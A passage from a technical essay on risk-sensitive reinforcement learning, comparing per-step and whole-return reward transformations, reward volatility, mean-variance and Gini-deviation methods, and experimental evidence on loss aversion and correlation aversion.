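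This works only if the function applies to the growth factor at each step, not to the amount of money gained. A gain of 50 scores 0.405 at a wealth of 100 but 0.049 at a wealth of 1,000, so no fixed f applied to the raw reward could produce both scores. More generally, a designer can choose any transformation h of the running total and reward the agent with the change in h at each step. Without discounting, the agent then receives a transformed total in instalments, as in Forethought's payment scheme.

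### Learning the transformation from data

An agent usually doesn't know how its rewards grow. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, estimate the transformation from a recorded run. They look for an h whose changes have about the same spread at every level of the running total R:

1. Record the total R at each step and the change that follows it.
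2. Plot R against the logarithm of the squared change and fit a smooth curve. This gives m(R), an estimate of the average squared change at each level.
3. Set h(x) = ∫ du/√m(u), which compresses the scale where changes are large and stretches it where they are small.
4. Train the agent on the changes in h.

In the coin game with F = 1, the average squared change at wealth u is ½(0.5u)² + ½(0.4u)² = 0.205u². Its square root is 0.453u, and integrating 1/(0.453u) gives 2.21 ln u. The method should therefore recover the logarithm, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect the agent's choices.

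Baumann and colleagues trained agents for 100,000 episodes with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, to choose F. They then ran each policy 100 times, with each run starting from 100 and lasting 1,000 rounds.

| Training signal | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Untransformed rewards | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Changes in the logarithm | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Changes in the learned h | 17,517 | 956,884 |

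The 100 runs were too few to include the rare runs that end in a fortune, so the untransformed agent seems to have failed even at maximising its mean. When Baumann and colleagues ran its policy a million times, the mean was about 48,000. A constant stake of 25 per cent would give a median of about 50,000, so both transformed agents probably fell short of the best policy. The results also vary too much for 100 runs to show whether the learned transformation is better than the logarithm.

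The evidence from two standard control tasks was mixed. The researchers trained agents with REINFORCE, which completes an episode before updating the policy, and changed the equipment before testing. In cart-pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, they doubled the pole's length and the number of steps, and the transformation helped slightly. In reacher, where a jointed arm reaches for a target, they made one link 50% longer. The standard agent's return was close to the minimum, while the agent trained with the transformation still performed well.

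The cart-pole improvement is hard to attribute to a curved transformation, because the agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. Every change in R is therefore 1, so m is constant and h is a straight line. The reacher result is more persuasive, though it comes from five training runs and one altered arm.

### Why the exponential agent staked nothing

Baumann and colleagues also trained agents on the coin game with the risk-averse exponential transformation. At every setting they tried, the agent learned to stake nothing. They argue that this happened because the transformation suits returns that grow quickly at first and then ever more slowly, like the logarithm of time, whereas wealth in the coin game grows exponentially.

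That explanation fits the risk-seeking exponential but not the risk-averse one. For 1 − exp(−αx) to rise by the same amount at every step, x has to reach infinity after a finite number of steps, as Forethought's payments did. A process that continues indefinitely cannot grow like that, so the growth argument does not support using exponential utility to make an agent cautious.

A simpler explanation is that the best stake for an agent with exponential utility over its total is a fixed sum, not a fixed fraction. In this gamble that sum is about 0.248/α. With α = 1, it is about a quarter of a unit out of 100, and the utilities are around e⁻¹⁰⁰, too small to learn from. With α = 0.01, it is about 25, which matches the Kelly stake at the start, but the agent would still stake only 25 once it had 10,000.

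### Later methods

In a tutorial, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe two alternatives to learning a transformation. One comes from *Beyond expected value* (2025), which adds an estimate of the growth rate to the usual objective:

(1 − λ) × expected discounted reward + λ × growth rate.

The estimate is a modified geometric mean of the returns over a sliding window of steps. With λ = 1 the agent learned a winning strategy in the coin game, and the method also beat ordinary multi-step Q-learning on cart-pole and a simulated lunar lander. It currently works only with a finite set of actions. The designer also has to choose λ, although the growth argument was meant to remove this sort of discretion.

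The other alternative, temporal training, leaves the rewards unchanged and has the agent make the same choice many times in one episode, carrying its wealth from one choice to the next. Suppose the agent can either keep its wealth or take a gamble that multiplies it by 0.6 with probability p and by 1.5 otherwise. An agent that maximises expected wealth gambles when p is below 0.56, while one that maximises growth gambles only when p is below 0.44. Repeating the choice within an episode moves the learned threshold from 0.56 towards 0.44.

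This shift probably depends on the agent's limited experience. For values of p between the two thresholds, gambling every time still gives the highest expected final wealth, however long the episode. But the large fortunes that produce this high average become so rare in long episodes that the agent hardly ever encounters one. With enough data, it might learn to gamble again.

The tutorial's opening example doesn't need a new objective. A delivery robot can take a direct route worth 90 points, with a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys it, or a safe route worth 80. The direct route has the higher average for a single trip, about 89, but a robot that always takes it will eventually be destroyed. Over enough trips, ordinary expected return already favours the safe route. Over 23 trips, the direct route has an expected total of 1,839 and the safe route 1,840, and the gap widens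 with more trips. In the coin game, by contrast, a longer horizon only increases the expected value of staking everything.

### The dispute with expected-utility theorists

Economists argued about this rule long before Peters, when others recommended it to investors. Paul Samuelson accepted that, over a long enough run, someone who maximises growth will almost certainly end up richer than someone who follows a different fixed strategy. He denied that this makes maximising growth right for everyone, since a person may care a lot about the few cases in which it does worse. For example, someone with the utility function −1/x, which is more risk-averse than the logarithm, should stake about 12.5 per cent of their wealth in each round of the coin game. That stake is best whether there are ten rounds or ten thousand, so playing more rounds gives this person no reason to move towards the 25 per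 cent that maximises growth.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reject the claim that expected utility theory depends on ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions, including those of a gamble that happens once, and nobody has to experience the average for the ranking to make sense. They also give an example in which maximising growth leads to an absurd choice. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes:

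- Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, leaving a tiny fraction of a cent.
- Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise multiplies it by 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The chance of ending with $10 million is above 99.9 per cent.

In powers of ten, A's average growth is −3 per round and B's is about −19, so the growth rule selects A. A defender can answer that the rule is meant for the long run, not for three rounds. But B's disaster is so rare that it takes about 6,900 rounds to become more likely than not. An agent with a limited lifetime needs a way to tell whether its run is long enough, and the growth rate alone does not provide one.

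In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Peters and Adamou maintain that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". If an agent with linear utility keeps accepting the coin gamble, the probability that its utility will fall approaches one. This is true, but Samuelson's point still applies, because such an agent accepts near-certain ruin in exchange for a tiny chance of a vast fortune. Peters and Adamou also argue that their theory predicts that people's apparent attitude to risk should change when the process changes, whereas expected utility leaves the utility function open.

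David Meder and colleagues tested this by having people make 312 choices between gambles that added to or subtracted from their money, and another 312 between gambles that multiplied it. The participants were more cautious with the multiplying gambles, as the theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues, commenting on an early version of the study, suggest another cause, which is that multiplying gambles are harder to evaluate and people tend to avoid risks they can't evaluate. The experimenters also carried out only ten randomly chosen rounds in each condition, so the participants had reason to think about the final payout rather than growth from one round to the next.

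Matthew Ford and John Kay raised a different objection, that the growth rule works only where no measurable uncertainty remains. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, answer that uncertainty is large in the regime where their model operates. The coin game supports their answer. After 1,000 rounds at the Kelly stake, about two-thirds of runs have an average growth rate between 0.3 and 1 per cent per round, but that range corresponds to final wealth between about 1,500 and 1.7 million. About 4 per cent of runs end below the 100 they started with. This uncertainty also supports Samuelson's objection, because a user who particularly wants to avoid losing money has a good reason to stake less than a quarter of their wealth.

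## Whether an interim loss matters when the total is unchanged

The steady plan (−1, −1) and the lumpy plan (0, −2) both lose a total of 2, yet an agent that transforms each reward prefers the steady one. Both losses are certain, so dislike of uncertainty can't justify that preference. It is justified only if a bad step does harm that a better step elsewhere doesn't make up for.

A trading desk may have such a reason if the bank shuts down any trader who loses more than 1.5 in a day. The steady plan stays within the limit, but the lumpy plan breaks it on the second day, and the trader then loses all later profits. The totals looked equal only because the model ended before those profits. A designer who knows the limit can add a state in which trading has ended and leave the rewards as they are, which is more accurate than using a smooth curve. With α = 1, the exponential penalises a loss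 of 1.4 about three-quarters as heavily as a loss of 1.6, although only the larger loss breaks the limit. The curve is more useful when nobody knows exactly where the limits are.

Survival needs work similarly. A hiker who needs two litres of water a day can't make up for three days without water by drinking eight litres on the fourth. An interim loss can also matter because it causes harm that nobody can undo, as in the insulin pump example.

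Transforming each reward is a mistake when a later gain requires an early loss. Suppose a firm can spend 3 on a machine that is certain to bring in 1 a year for the next five years. Ignoring discounting, the investment gains 2 overall. With α = 1, the investment scores f(−3) + 5f(1) = −19.09 + 3.16 = −15.93, while doing nothing scores 0, so the firm refuses to invest. It refuses for any α above about 0.25, even though the investment carries no risk.

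The hiker and the firm differ in whether a surplus at one step can cover a shortage at another. People can save and borrow, so an income of 0 and then 4 can pay for the same spending as an income of 2 and 2. The discounted utility model applies its curve to consumption, so an uneven income does no harm in that model if the person can spread the spending evenly. A designer who applies f to cash flows is applying the curve to the wrong quantity. Recording changes in net worth would also help, because a firm that swaps 3 in cash for a machine worth at least 3 has not lost anything.

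### Reward volatility

In finance, the choice between the two views depends partly on who checks the results, and when. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, argue that a low variance of the return may suit a long-term investment that people judge on its profit at the end of the year. For other investments, people evaluate interim results frequently, so the daily profit or loss should also vary little. Bisi and colleagues therefore define a measure of short-term risk, which they call reward volatility:

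ν² = E[(R − J)²].

Here R is the reward at a randomly chosen step, and J is the average of R. Step t has probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, so earlier steps are more likely. The agent maximises J − λν², where λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily the volatility ν² is penalised.

This is closely related to the per-step exponential. Bisi and colleagues show that for small α, the average transformed reward, converted back to the scale of rewards, is roughly J − (α/2)ν². The insulin pump's ten hours, weighted equally, have a mean J of 0.4 and a volatility ν² of 3.24. At α = 0.1, the approximation gives 0.24, and the exact soft minimum is 0.21.

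The exponential always gives a larger reward a higher score, but under the volatility measure, a reward far above the average counts as risk, just as one far below it does.

### Bounding the variance of the return

Low volatility also limits long-term risk. Bisi and colleagues prove that

Var(G) ≤ ν²/(1 − γ)².

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the square of a weighted sum. If dₜ is the gap between the reward at step t and the average J, then

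(Σ γᵗdₜ)² ≤ (Σ γᵗ)(Σ γᵗdₜ²).

The average of the left-hand side is the variance of the return. On the right, the first sum is 1/(1 − γ), and the average of the second is ν²/(1 − γ). Multiplying them gives the bound.

For two undiscounted steps, the same argument gives Var(G) ≤ 4ν². The four plans show how much room the bound leaves.

| Plan | Reward volatility | Variance of the return | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
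| Steady | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lumpy | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Separate coins | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| One coin | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The one-coin plan reaches the bound because both of its steps deviate from the average in the same direction and by the same amount. In the lumpy plan the deviations cancel, so the return has no variance.

Over long periods the bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, the upper limit on the return's standard deviation is 100 times the standard deviation of a single reward. If the rewards are independent with the same mean and variance, the actual ratio is only about 7. A designer who relies on the bound alone to keep the return's standard deviation below 10 would have to keep the single-step standard deviation below 0.1, but with independent rewards 1.4 would be enough. An agent could give up a lot of reward to meet the stricter limit.

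The converse does not hold, so a low variance of the return does not guarantee low volatility. Bisi and colleagues mention a share that starts and ends the day at the same price but moves in complex ways in between. An investor who holds it all day neither gains nor loses money, however large those movements are.

They also construct a deterministic example in which an agent repeats one of two actions for ever. Action a gives alternating rewards of −1 and 1/γ, and action b gives rewards ten times as large. With γ = 0.9, a loses 1 and then gains 1.11, while b loses 10 and then gains 11.11. Both actions have an average reward of 0 and a return variance of 0, but a has a volatility of 1/γ and b has 100/γ. An agent that considers only the mean and variance of the return is indifferent between them, and one that minimises volatility chooses a.

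Bisi and colleagues then make b slightly more profitable, with an average reward of ε/(1 + γ), twice that of a. The agent that penalizes return variance now always chooses b, however small ε is, even though b brings a loss of about 10 in every cycle. The agent that penalizes volatility weighs the gain in average reward against the added volatility. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it chooses a whenever λ is above about 0.00024.

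They present this as a success for volatility, which is right if the agent must survive each loss of 10. But b also describes a sound investment that reliably pays back more than it cost, and a firm with enough cash should choose it. The example shows that volatility detects interim losses, but it doesn't settle whether they matter.

### Two financial simulations

Volatility is easier to optimise than the variance of the return. The expected future volatility after taking action a in state s satisfies

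X(s, a) = (R(s, a) − J)² + γE[X(s′, a′)],

which has the same additive form as the ordinary Bellman equation. Bisi and colleagues used it to build two algorithms. VOLA-PG adjusts the policy directly in the direction that improves J − λν². TRVO does the same but limits how far one update can change the policy, and in its ideal form no update makes the objective worse.

They tested VOLA-PG and TRVO on a portfolio of two assets over 50 steps. The liquid asset grew by a factor of 1.001 per step. The illiquid asset's interest factor switched between 1.1 and 2 with a probability of 10 per cent, and the asset had a 5 per cent chance of default. The agent could buy up to ten units of the illiquid asset per step at 0.02 each, and each unit took four steps to mature. As λ varied, VOLA-PG achieved almost the same combinations of expected return and return variance as an algorithm designed to reduce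 return variance, with lower reward volatility.

The reward in this test was the change in liquid assets. An agent that buys a unit therefore records a loss immediately, even though it still owns the unit, and a large gain when the unit matures. As with the firm's machine, some of the volatility comes from how the purchase is recorded, so the result doesn't show that a less volatile agent took less financial risk.

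The other simulation used daily prices of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from the 1980s to 2019. Each episode lasted 50 days, and each day the agent could bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out. Its inputs were the last ten daily price changes, its current position and the time left in the episode. Each day's reward was the profit or loss from that day's price movement, minus a fee of 0.00007 per unit of change in the agent's position.

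This test compared TRVO with a standard algorithm trained on (1 − exp(−cR))/c, the per-step exponential with a different scale. TRVO produced better combinations of expected return and volatility. The exponential agent became unstable when Bisi and colleagues raised c too far, so they could not find its most cautious setting. VOLA-PG did worse than TRVO with the same number of training iterations because it had not finished learning. The comparison favours TRVO as an algorithm, but it doesn't show that volatility is a better definition of risk, because the test also used volatility to measure risk. Bisi and colleagues did not test trading on new data from outside the training distribution, which they left to future work.

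### Turning volatility into an ordinary reward

The formula for volatility contains the agent's average reward J. When the policy improves, J changes, and so does the penalty for every reward the agent has already seen. Standard algorithms assume a fixed reward function, so they can't directly use R − λ(R − J)² as the reward.

Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by holding the average still while the agent learns. Writing the variance as E[R²] − (E[R])² turns the objective into E[R] − λE[R²] + λ(E[R])². The last square is awkward, but for any number m,

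m² = max over y of (2my − y²),

and the maximum occurs at y = m. Replacing (E[R])² with this expression introduces a new variable y, and the method alternates between two steps:

1. Set y to the average reward of the current policy.
2. Keep y fixed and train the agent on the reward r − λr² + 2λry.

Up to a constant, the new reward is r − λ(r − y)², the original reward minus a penalty for its distance from the last measured average. Any ordinary algorithm can do the training in step 2. If it finds the best policy each time, the objective never falls from one round to the next.

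For example, all four plans average a reward of −1 per step, so y = −1. With λ = ½, a reward of −1 becomes −0.5, while rewards of 0 and −2 stay the same. The steady plan now totals −1 and the lumpy plan −2, so the agent chooses the steady plan.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and added random noise to every action. They combined it with TD3, a widely used risk-neutral algorithm, set λ to 1 and trained each agent for a million steps. They then ran each agent for 100 more episodes. The table compares the risk-averse agents with ordinary TD3.

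| Task | Change in mean return | Change in variance of the return |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −3% | −71% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% |
| Inverted double pendulum | +1% | −41% |
| HalfCheetah | −44% | −98% |
| Walker2d | −55% | −88% |
| Ant | −53% | −96% |
| Reacher | −1% | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0% | 0% |

On the first three tasks, the agent became much more consistent and lost almost none of its return. On the next three, it lost about half its return. Part of the fall in variance there could come from the smaller returns alone, since halving every return would cut the variance by 75 per cent. But the variance fell by more than that on all three, and the ratio of mean to standard deviation rose by 30 per cent for Walker2d, 130 per cent for Ant and 285 per cent for HalfCheetah.

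The new method also beat Zhang and colleagues' version of TRVO on seven of the eight tasks, measured by the return's mean minus its variance. Older methods that directly reduce the variance of the return learned almost nothing, except for one on Reacher. For these robots, the easiest way to make the total more predictable was to make each step more predictable. This supports using volatility as a practical substitute for return variance, as Zhang and colleagues present it, but doesn't show whether an interim loss matters when the total is certain.

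### When a large prize counts as risk

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, reject volatility as a substitute for the variance of the return. They object that when the policy, environment and rewards are all deterministic, the return has no variance, but the volatility is above zero unless every reward is the same. Someone who cares about interim losses will reply that volatility is supposed to measure those differences between rewards. The paper's maze example is much harder to answer.

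Each move in the maze normally gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns a fixed prize. The shortest route crosses a red square where the reward is −15, −1 or 13, with probabilities of 40, 20 and 40 per cent. A slightly longer route avoids the square, so its return is certain. Raising the prize from 10 to 20 leaves the safe route's return certain but increases its volatility from 10 to 36.4, because the prize is further from the other rewards.

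With a prize of 20 and λ = 0.2, mean-variance policy iteration found the safe route. With a prize of 40 it failed. At the start of training the average reward is slightly below zero, and the modified reward for reaching the goal is

40 − 0.2 × 40² + 2 × 0.2 × 40 × (−0.0952) ≈ −281.5.

When the prize is doubled, the agent's best policy becomes avoiding the goal, because it loses only about 95 by wandering for all 100 permitted steps.

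The wandering results from the objective J − λν², not from a fault in the algorithm. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, and no further rewards once an episode ends, wandering scores about −0.11. The safe route scores −0.07 with a prize of 20 and −0.29 with a prize of 40, so wandering scores higher only with the larger prize.

Transforming each reward with the exponential would avoid this mistake. With α = 1 and no discounting, ten moves followed by the prize score about −16, and a hundred moves of wandering score about −172, whether the prize is 20 or 40. The example is therefore an argument against measuring short-term risk by variance, which penalizes unexpectedly high rewards, but it doesn't weaken the general case for transforming each reward.

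A similar problem occurred in a lunar lander simulation, where a successful landing earns a reward of 100, far more than any other step. Mean-variance policy iteration turned that reward negative and did not learn to land. The method did learn to avoid noisy regions in three robot tasks where the noise depended on the robot's position. In two other robot tasks, the noise faded as the robot moved forward, but the method showed no clear tendency to move forward.

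Luo and colleagues propose replacing variance with the Gini deviation, half the average gap between two independent draws of the return:

GD(G) = ½E|G₁ − G₂|.

The Gini deviation doesn't square the gap between totals, so doubling the rewards doubles it but quadruples the variance. The algorithm based on it learned to land on the side without added noise and earned about as much as a risk-neutral one. But the Gini deviation measures the spread of the total, so it is 0 for both the steady plan and the lumpy one, and a designer can't use it to limit daily losses.

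*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) later compared nine measures, also concentrating on the total. Those based on variance made training unstable because their learning rule squares the return, so one unusually large return can cause an enormous update. The Gini deviation performed consistently, as did a measure of how far the average of the worst returns falls below the mean. These results are a reason to avoid squared returns, but they cover only long-term risk.

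### How often people look at their results

People often react to interim losses even when they say they are investing for the long term. Benartzi and Thaler (1995), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, used this to explain why shares have earned so much more than bonds. Their theory of myopic loss aversion assumes that people are much more sensitive to losses than to gains, and that even long-term investors evaluate their portfolios frequently. Shares lose money in many single years but in far fewer long periods, so an investor who checks often sees more losses and demands a higher return for holding shares. In their simulations, the observed gap in returns fitted earlier estimates of loss aversion if investors evaluated their portfolios about once a year. The theory could therefore account for the gap, but Benartzi and Thaler inferred the one-year period by fitting the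 model and did not observe how often investors evaluated their portfolios.

Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters's *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (1997) tested the idea in the laboratory. In each of nine rounds, participants received 200 cents and could bet any part of it. They lost the bet with probability two-thirds and won 2.5 times the bet with probability one-third, so the average gain was about 17 per cent of the bet. One group chose a bet and saw the result every round. The other fixed its bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. The first group bet 50.5 per cent of its money on average, and the second bet 67.4 per cent.

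A simple per-step transformation predicts a difference in this direction. Suppose a person counts gains at face value and multiplies losses by k. For a bet of 1, a single round is worth (2.5 − 2k)/3, which is negative if k is above 1.25. Three rounds lose money overall only if all three bets fail, which has a 30 per cent chance, and the combined bet is attractive if k is below about 1.56. A person with k = 1.4 would refuse each round judged alone but accept all three together. At k = 2.25, a common estimate, the person would refuse both, so the model doesn't explain why both groups bet half their money or more. The experiment also gave the second group fewer chances to change its bet, so seeing results less often may not account for the whole difference.

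Professional traders also take less risk when they see results more often. Michael Haigh and John List repeated the experiment with traders from the Chicago Board of Trade in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (2005). The traders bet about 45 per cent of their money when they saw every result and about 75 per cent when they saw combined results, a larger shift than among students. *Myopic Loss Aversion*, an article on behavioraleconomics.com, reports what it describes as the first evidence of the effect from a natural field experiment with professional traders. Those who received price information less often invested about a third more in risky assets.

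The effect doesn't always appear in more realistic conditions. John Beshears and colleagues, in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk Taking?* (2017), had people invest in real mutual funds over a year. Showing them returns less often, or for the portfolio as a whole, did not change how much they put into shares. The laboratory effect also did not hold when the researchers changed the distribution of the risky asset's returns or added a delay of several days between the choice and the result.

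None of these experiments shows that people endorse judging each step separately. Gneezy and Potters offered both groups the same odds, and the group that saw every result gave up about 6 cents a round in expected winnings. A participant who saw the two sets of choices side by side might call the more cautious one a mistake, or might stand by it because each visible loss was unpleasant and avoiding it was worth a few cents. To find out, researchers would have to explain the inconsistency to participants and ask whether they want to revise their bets.

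If someone stands by the cautious choice because losses are unpleasant to watch, their reason applies only while they are watching. When an agent invests for a person who reads only the annual statement, that person doesn't see the daily losses, so copying the traders' caution would lower the expected return without sparing anyone distress.

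## Correlated steps, step length and scale

An investor who reads only the annual statement may not mind single bad days, but she has reason to care whether they occur together. If each day's loss has its own cause, good days will usually make up for bad ones by the end of the year, but if one cause drives every day, she may lose everything. An agent that transforms each day's reward is indifferent between these two years, as long as each day's odds are the same in both.

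The proof is short, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are independent:

E[Σ γᵗ f(Rₜ)] = Σ γᵗ E[f(Rₜ)] = Σ γᵗ Σᵣ P(Rₜ = r) f(r).

The last expression depends on the probability of each reward at each step, but not on the probability that two steps go badly together. Plans whose odds match at every step therefore tie for any f, even one that changes from step to step. For example, a plan in which the second coin always lands opposite to the first scores −6.39, as do the separate-coins and one-coin plans. If f applies to the total instead, the opposite-coins plan still scores −6.39, because its rewards always add up to −2, but the separate-coins plan scores −16.59 and the one-coin plan −26.80.

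Sargent and Stachurski illustrate the tie with a job for life. A worker can have her boss toss one coin on the first day, which fixes her pay at $10,000 or $1 a day for ever, or toss a new coin every day for the same amounts. She consumes each day's pay as it arrives. Someone who dreads a whole life on $1 a day will prefer the daily coin. Someone who can't bear to go without about half the time might prefer the single coin, which gives her an even chance of never going without. A worker whose score is the sum of each day's transformed pay is indifferent between the two.

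The indifference comes from averaging the sums, not from f. A designer could keep the transformed rewards but score each plan by the average of its worst half of outcomes, which gives −9.58 for separate coins and −12.78 for one coin. However, the ordinary Bellman equation, the main advantage of transforming each reward, would no longer apply.

The tie also requires that the agent has no decisions left to make. Suppose that after seeing the first result, it can accept a certain loss of 1.2 in place of the second. With separate coins, an agent that transforms each reward always accepts, and the plan scores −5.51. With one coin, it accepts only after a −2, and the plan scores −4.35. One coin is now better because the first result reveals the second. Without the option to accept the certain loss, an agent that transforms the total prefers separate coins, because one coin makes the worst total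 more likely. With the option, it also prefers one coin, which scores −11.77 compared with −12.93 for separate coins.

### How much people mind correlation

Economists use the term "correlation aversion" for the preference for separate coins over one coin. The idea goes back to *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* (Richard, 1975), which defines a kind of risk aversion that can arise only when utility depends on more than one attribute. Of the paper's three separable forms of utility, which include the additive form, only the "negative multiplicative form" has this aversion. Exponential utility over a total has this form, since for two rewards x and y it equals 1 − exp(−αx) · exp(−αy).

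*Risk Aversion, Intertemporal Elasticity of Substitution and Correlation Aversion* (Bommier, 2007) relates correlation aversion to the two attitudes that Epstein–Zin preferences separate, aversion to risk and aversion to unevenness over time. When a person is indifferent to correlation, a single number determines both. Any gap between the two depends in a simple way on how strongly the person dislikes correlation.

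To measure the strength of this dislike, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, the manuscript of a paper published in 2018, fitted the formula

E[φ(Σ Dₜ u(xₜ))],

where xₜ is a payment and Dₜ its discount weight. The function u curves each payment, and φ curves the total. If φ is a straight line, this is a per-step transformation, and if u is a straight line, it is a return transformation, so the data can show whether people need both curves.

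The experiment took place in 2009 with 413 Danes, chosen to represent the adult population. Besides ordinary choices about risk and delay, they chose between pairs of lotteries that paid out on two dates. In one pair, lottery A gave 3,850 kroner on one date and 100 on the other, in random order. Lottery B gave either 3,850 on both dates or 100 on both. Both fitted curves were concave, with an exponent of 0.65 for u and 0.68 for φ (an exponent of 1 would be a straight line). At even odds, lottery B has an expected total of 3,950 kroner, and a person with these curves would give up 1,522 of it to remove the risk. If φ were a straight line, the figure would be 910, so correlation aversion accounts for about 40 per cent of the premium.

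When Andersen and colleagues forced φ to be a straight line and fitted the model again, the exponent of u fell from 0.65 to 0.45 and the fit became clearly worse. Anyone who fits an additive model therefore mistakes part of people's dislike of correlation for a dislike of uneven payments. A designer who estimates f from people's choices and assumes that scores add up could make the same mistake and choose too steep a curve.

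Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, measured correlation aversion without fitting a formula. They asked 256 students what sum today they valued as much as a lottery that made two payments, each of €5 or €10, on different dates. In one lottery the two amounts were always the same, in another they were always different, and in a third they were independent. On average, the students valued the lottery with different amounts 5.6 to 8.0 per cent more than the one with equal amounts, depending on the dates. Correlation aversion was weaker than ordinary risk aversion, since the students valued two certain payments of €7.50 at 9 to 27 per cent more than the independent lottery.

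Between 31 and 38 per cent of students preferred independent payments to equal ones, 40 to 43 per cent were indifferent and 21 to 27 per cent preferred equal ones. The share who were truly indifferent may be smaller, because the students answered by choosing from a list of 20 amounts that rose from €1 to €20. An effect of 7 per cent on a lottery worth at most about €15 amounts to about one row of the list, so a student could dislike correlation and still give the same answer for both lotteries.

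Coarse answers may also explain part of the study's most surprising result, that only 32 to 42 per cent of students had matching attitudes to equal and different payments. The independent lottery is an even mixture of the other two, because independent payments come out equal half the time and different half the time. Anyone who maximises the expected utility of the whole sequence must therefore value it exactly halfway between them, just as −16.59 lies halfway between −6.39 and −26.80. If such a person dislikes equal payments relative to independent ones, they must also like different payments. Rohde and Yu conclude that most students violated expected utility over sequences. One possible reason is that people give some probabilities too much weight. But random errors would also produce mismatches, because a student who accidentally overvalued the independent lottery would appear to dislike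 equal payments more and like different payments less.

The stakes were also small. Someone with savings can spend the same amount this month whether they receive €5 or €10, so we can learn little from the experiment about correlated hardship. Still, both studies show that the average person is not indifferent to correlation, as a sum of transformed rewards would require.

Designers sometimes want an agent to be indifferent to correlation between steps. Suppose an agent delivers meals to a different household every day. A shared fault that spoils either every meal or none leaves each household with the same odds of a spoiled meal as separate faults would. A designer who considers only those odds should score the two cases equally. But the company should score the shared fault as worse, because a month of spoiled meals could bankrupt it.

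### What a Markovian reward can express

The designer cannot solve the problem by replacing f with another function h of each reward, because no h makes the sum over the steps always equal f of the total. For two rewards of 0, h(0) + h(0) must equal f(0) = 0, so h(0) must be 0. For a reward of 0 and one of −2, h(−2) must then equal f(−2) = −6.39. The sum for two rewards of −2 would therefore be −12.78, but f(−4) is −53.60.

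Skalse and Abate prove a general version for Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. Take two such reward functions with the same states, actions and discount factor γ, and call their returns G₁ and G₂. If γ is at least 0.5 and the two returns rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, then

G₁ = a + bG₂, with b > 0.

The two returns then differ only in scale, so no Markovian reward has a return equal to the exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of another return, unless the original reward is trivial.

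The theorem also limits what a per-step transformation can do. If f is curved over the rewards that can occur, the new return is not a rescaled version of the old one, so f must change the ranking of some sequences that involve no chance. If only two rewards can occur, f does not make the agent risk-averse. With rewards of 0 and −2, for example, f multiplies every reward by 3.19, so the agent remains risk-neutral about the number of bad steps.

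How much this matters depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate define a task as a ranking of all policies from best to worst. Under a weaker definition, a task is a single desired policy, and a Markovian reward can express any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The designer can give a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. But to write that reward, the designer must already know what the agent should do. Skalse and Abate prefer the ranking because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

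They leave open whether γ has to be at least 0.5, but some lower limit is necessary. With γ = 0.1 and possible rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the first step at which two sequences differ in reward outweighs all later steps. The same is true with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so both reward functions rank all sequences in the same order, although neither return is a rescaled version of the other. The limit matters little in practice, because designers usually set γ to 0.9 or more.

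The condition about "all conceivable sequences" matters more, because it includes sequences that could never happen in a given environment. If only one path leads to each state, as in a tree, a designer can give a complete path any score by placing the right reward at its end. Skalse and Abate object that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would produce different behaviour in any other environment.

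### Adding the past to the state

The usual reply is to augment the state, which *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) also suggests for nonlinear utilities. Once the state contains the running total y, the designer can reward the agent with the change in the transformed total, f(y + r) − f(y), as Baumann and colleagues did with log wealth. Each change is an ordinary Markovian reward on the larger set of states, so this does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed set of states. With discounting, y is the discounted total so far, and the designer must divide each difference by the current discount weight, so the state must also include the time step.

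This restores expressiveness, but steps are no longer judged separately, because the score for each one depends on everything before it. The agent may also have to learn the same lesson again for each total. If it has learned to avoid a slippery corner after losing 3, it has no estimate for the same corner after losing 4, unless its learning method generalises between the two. Someone also has to decide when the total starts. A trading agent that resets its total every month will usually take different risks on the first of the month from one that has counted since January. Exponential utility without discounting avoids both the relearning and the choice of starting point, because past rewards don't affect the agent's decisions.

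A smaller memory is sometimes enough. Suppose the state records only whether the previous step was bad, and the agent loses an extra 3 points for a second bad step in a row. The separate-coins plan now scores −7.14 and the one-coin plan −7.89, so the agent prefers separate coins. Recording the previous step at most doubles the number of states. But the designer has to know that consecutive bad steps are the ones that matter, since the penalty would miss a shared cause that affects every third step.

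### Shorter steps

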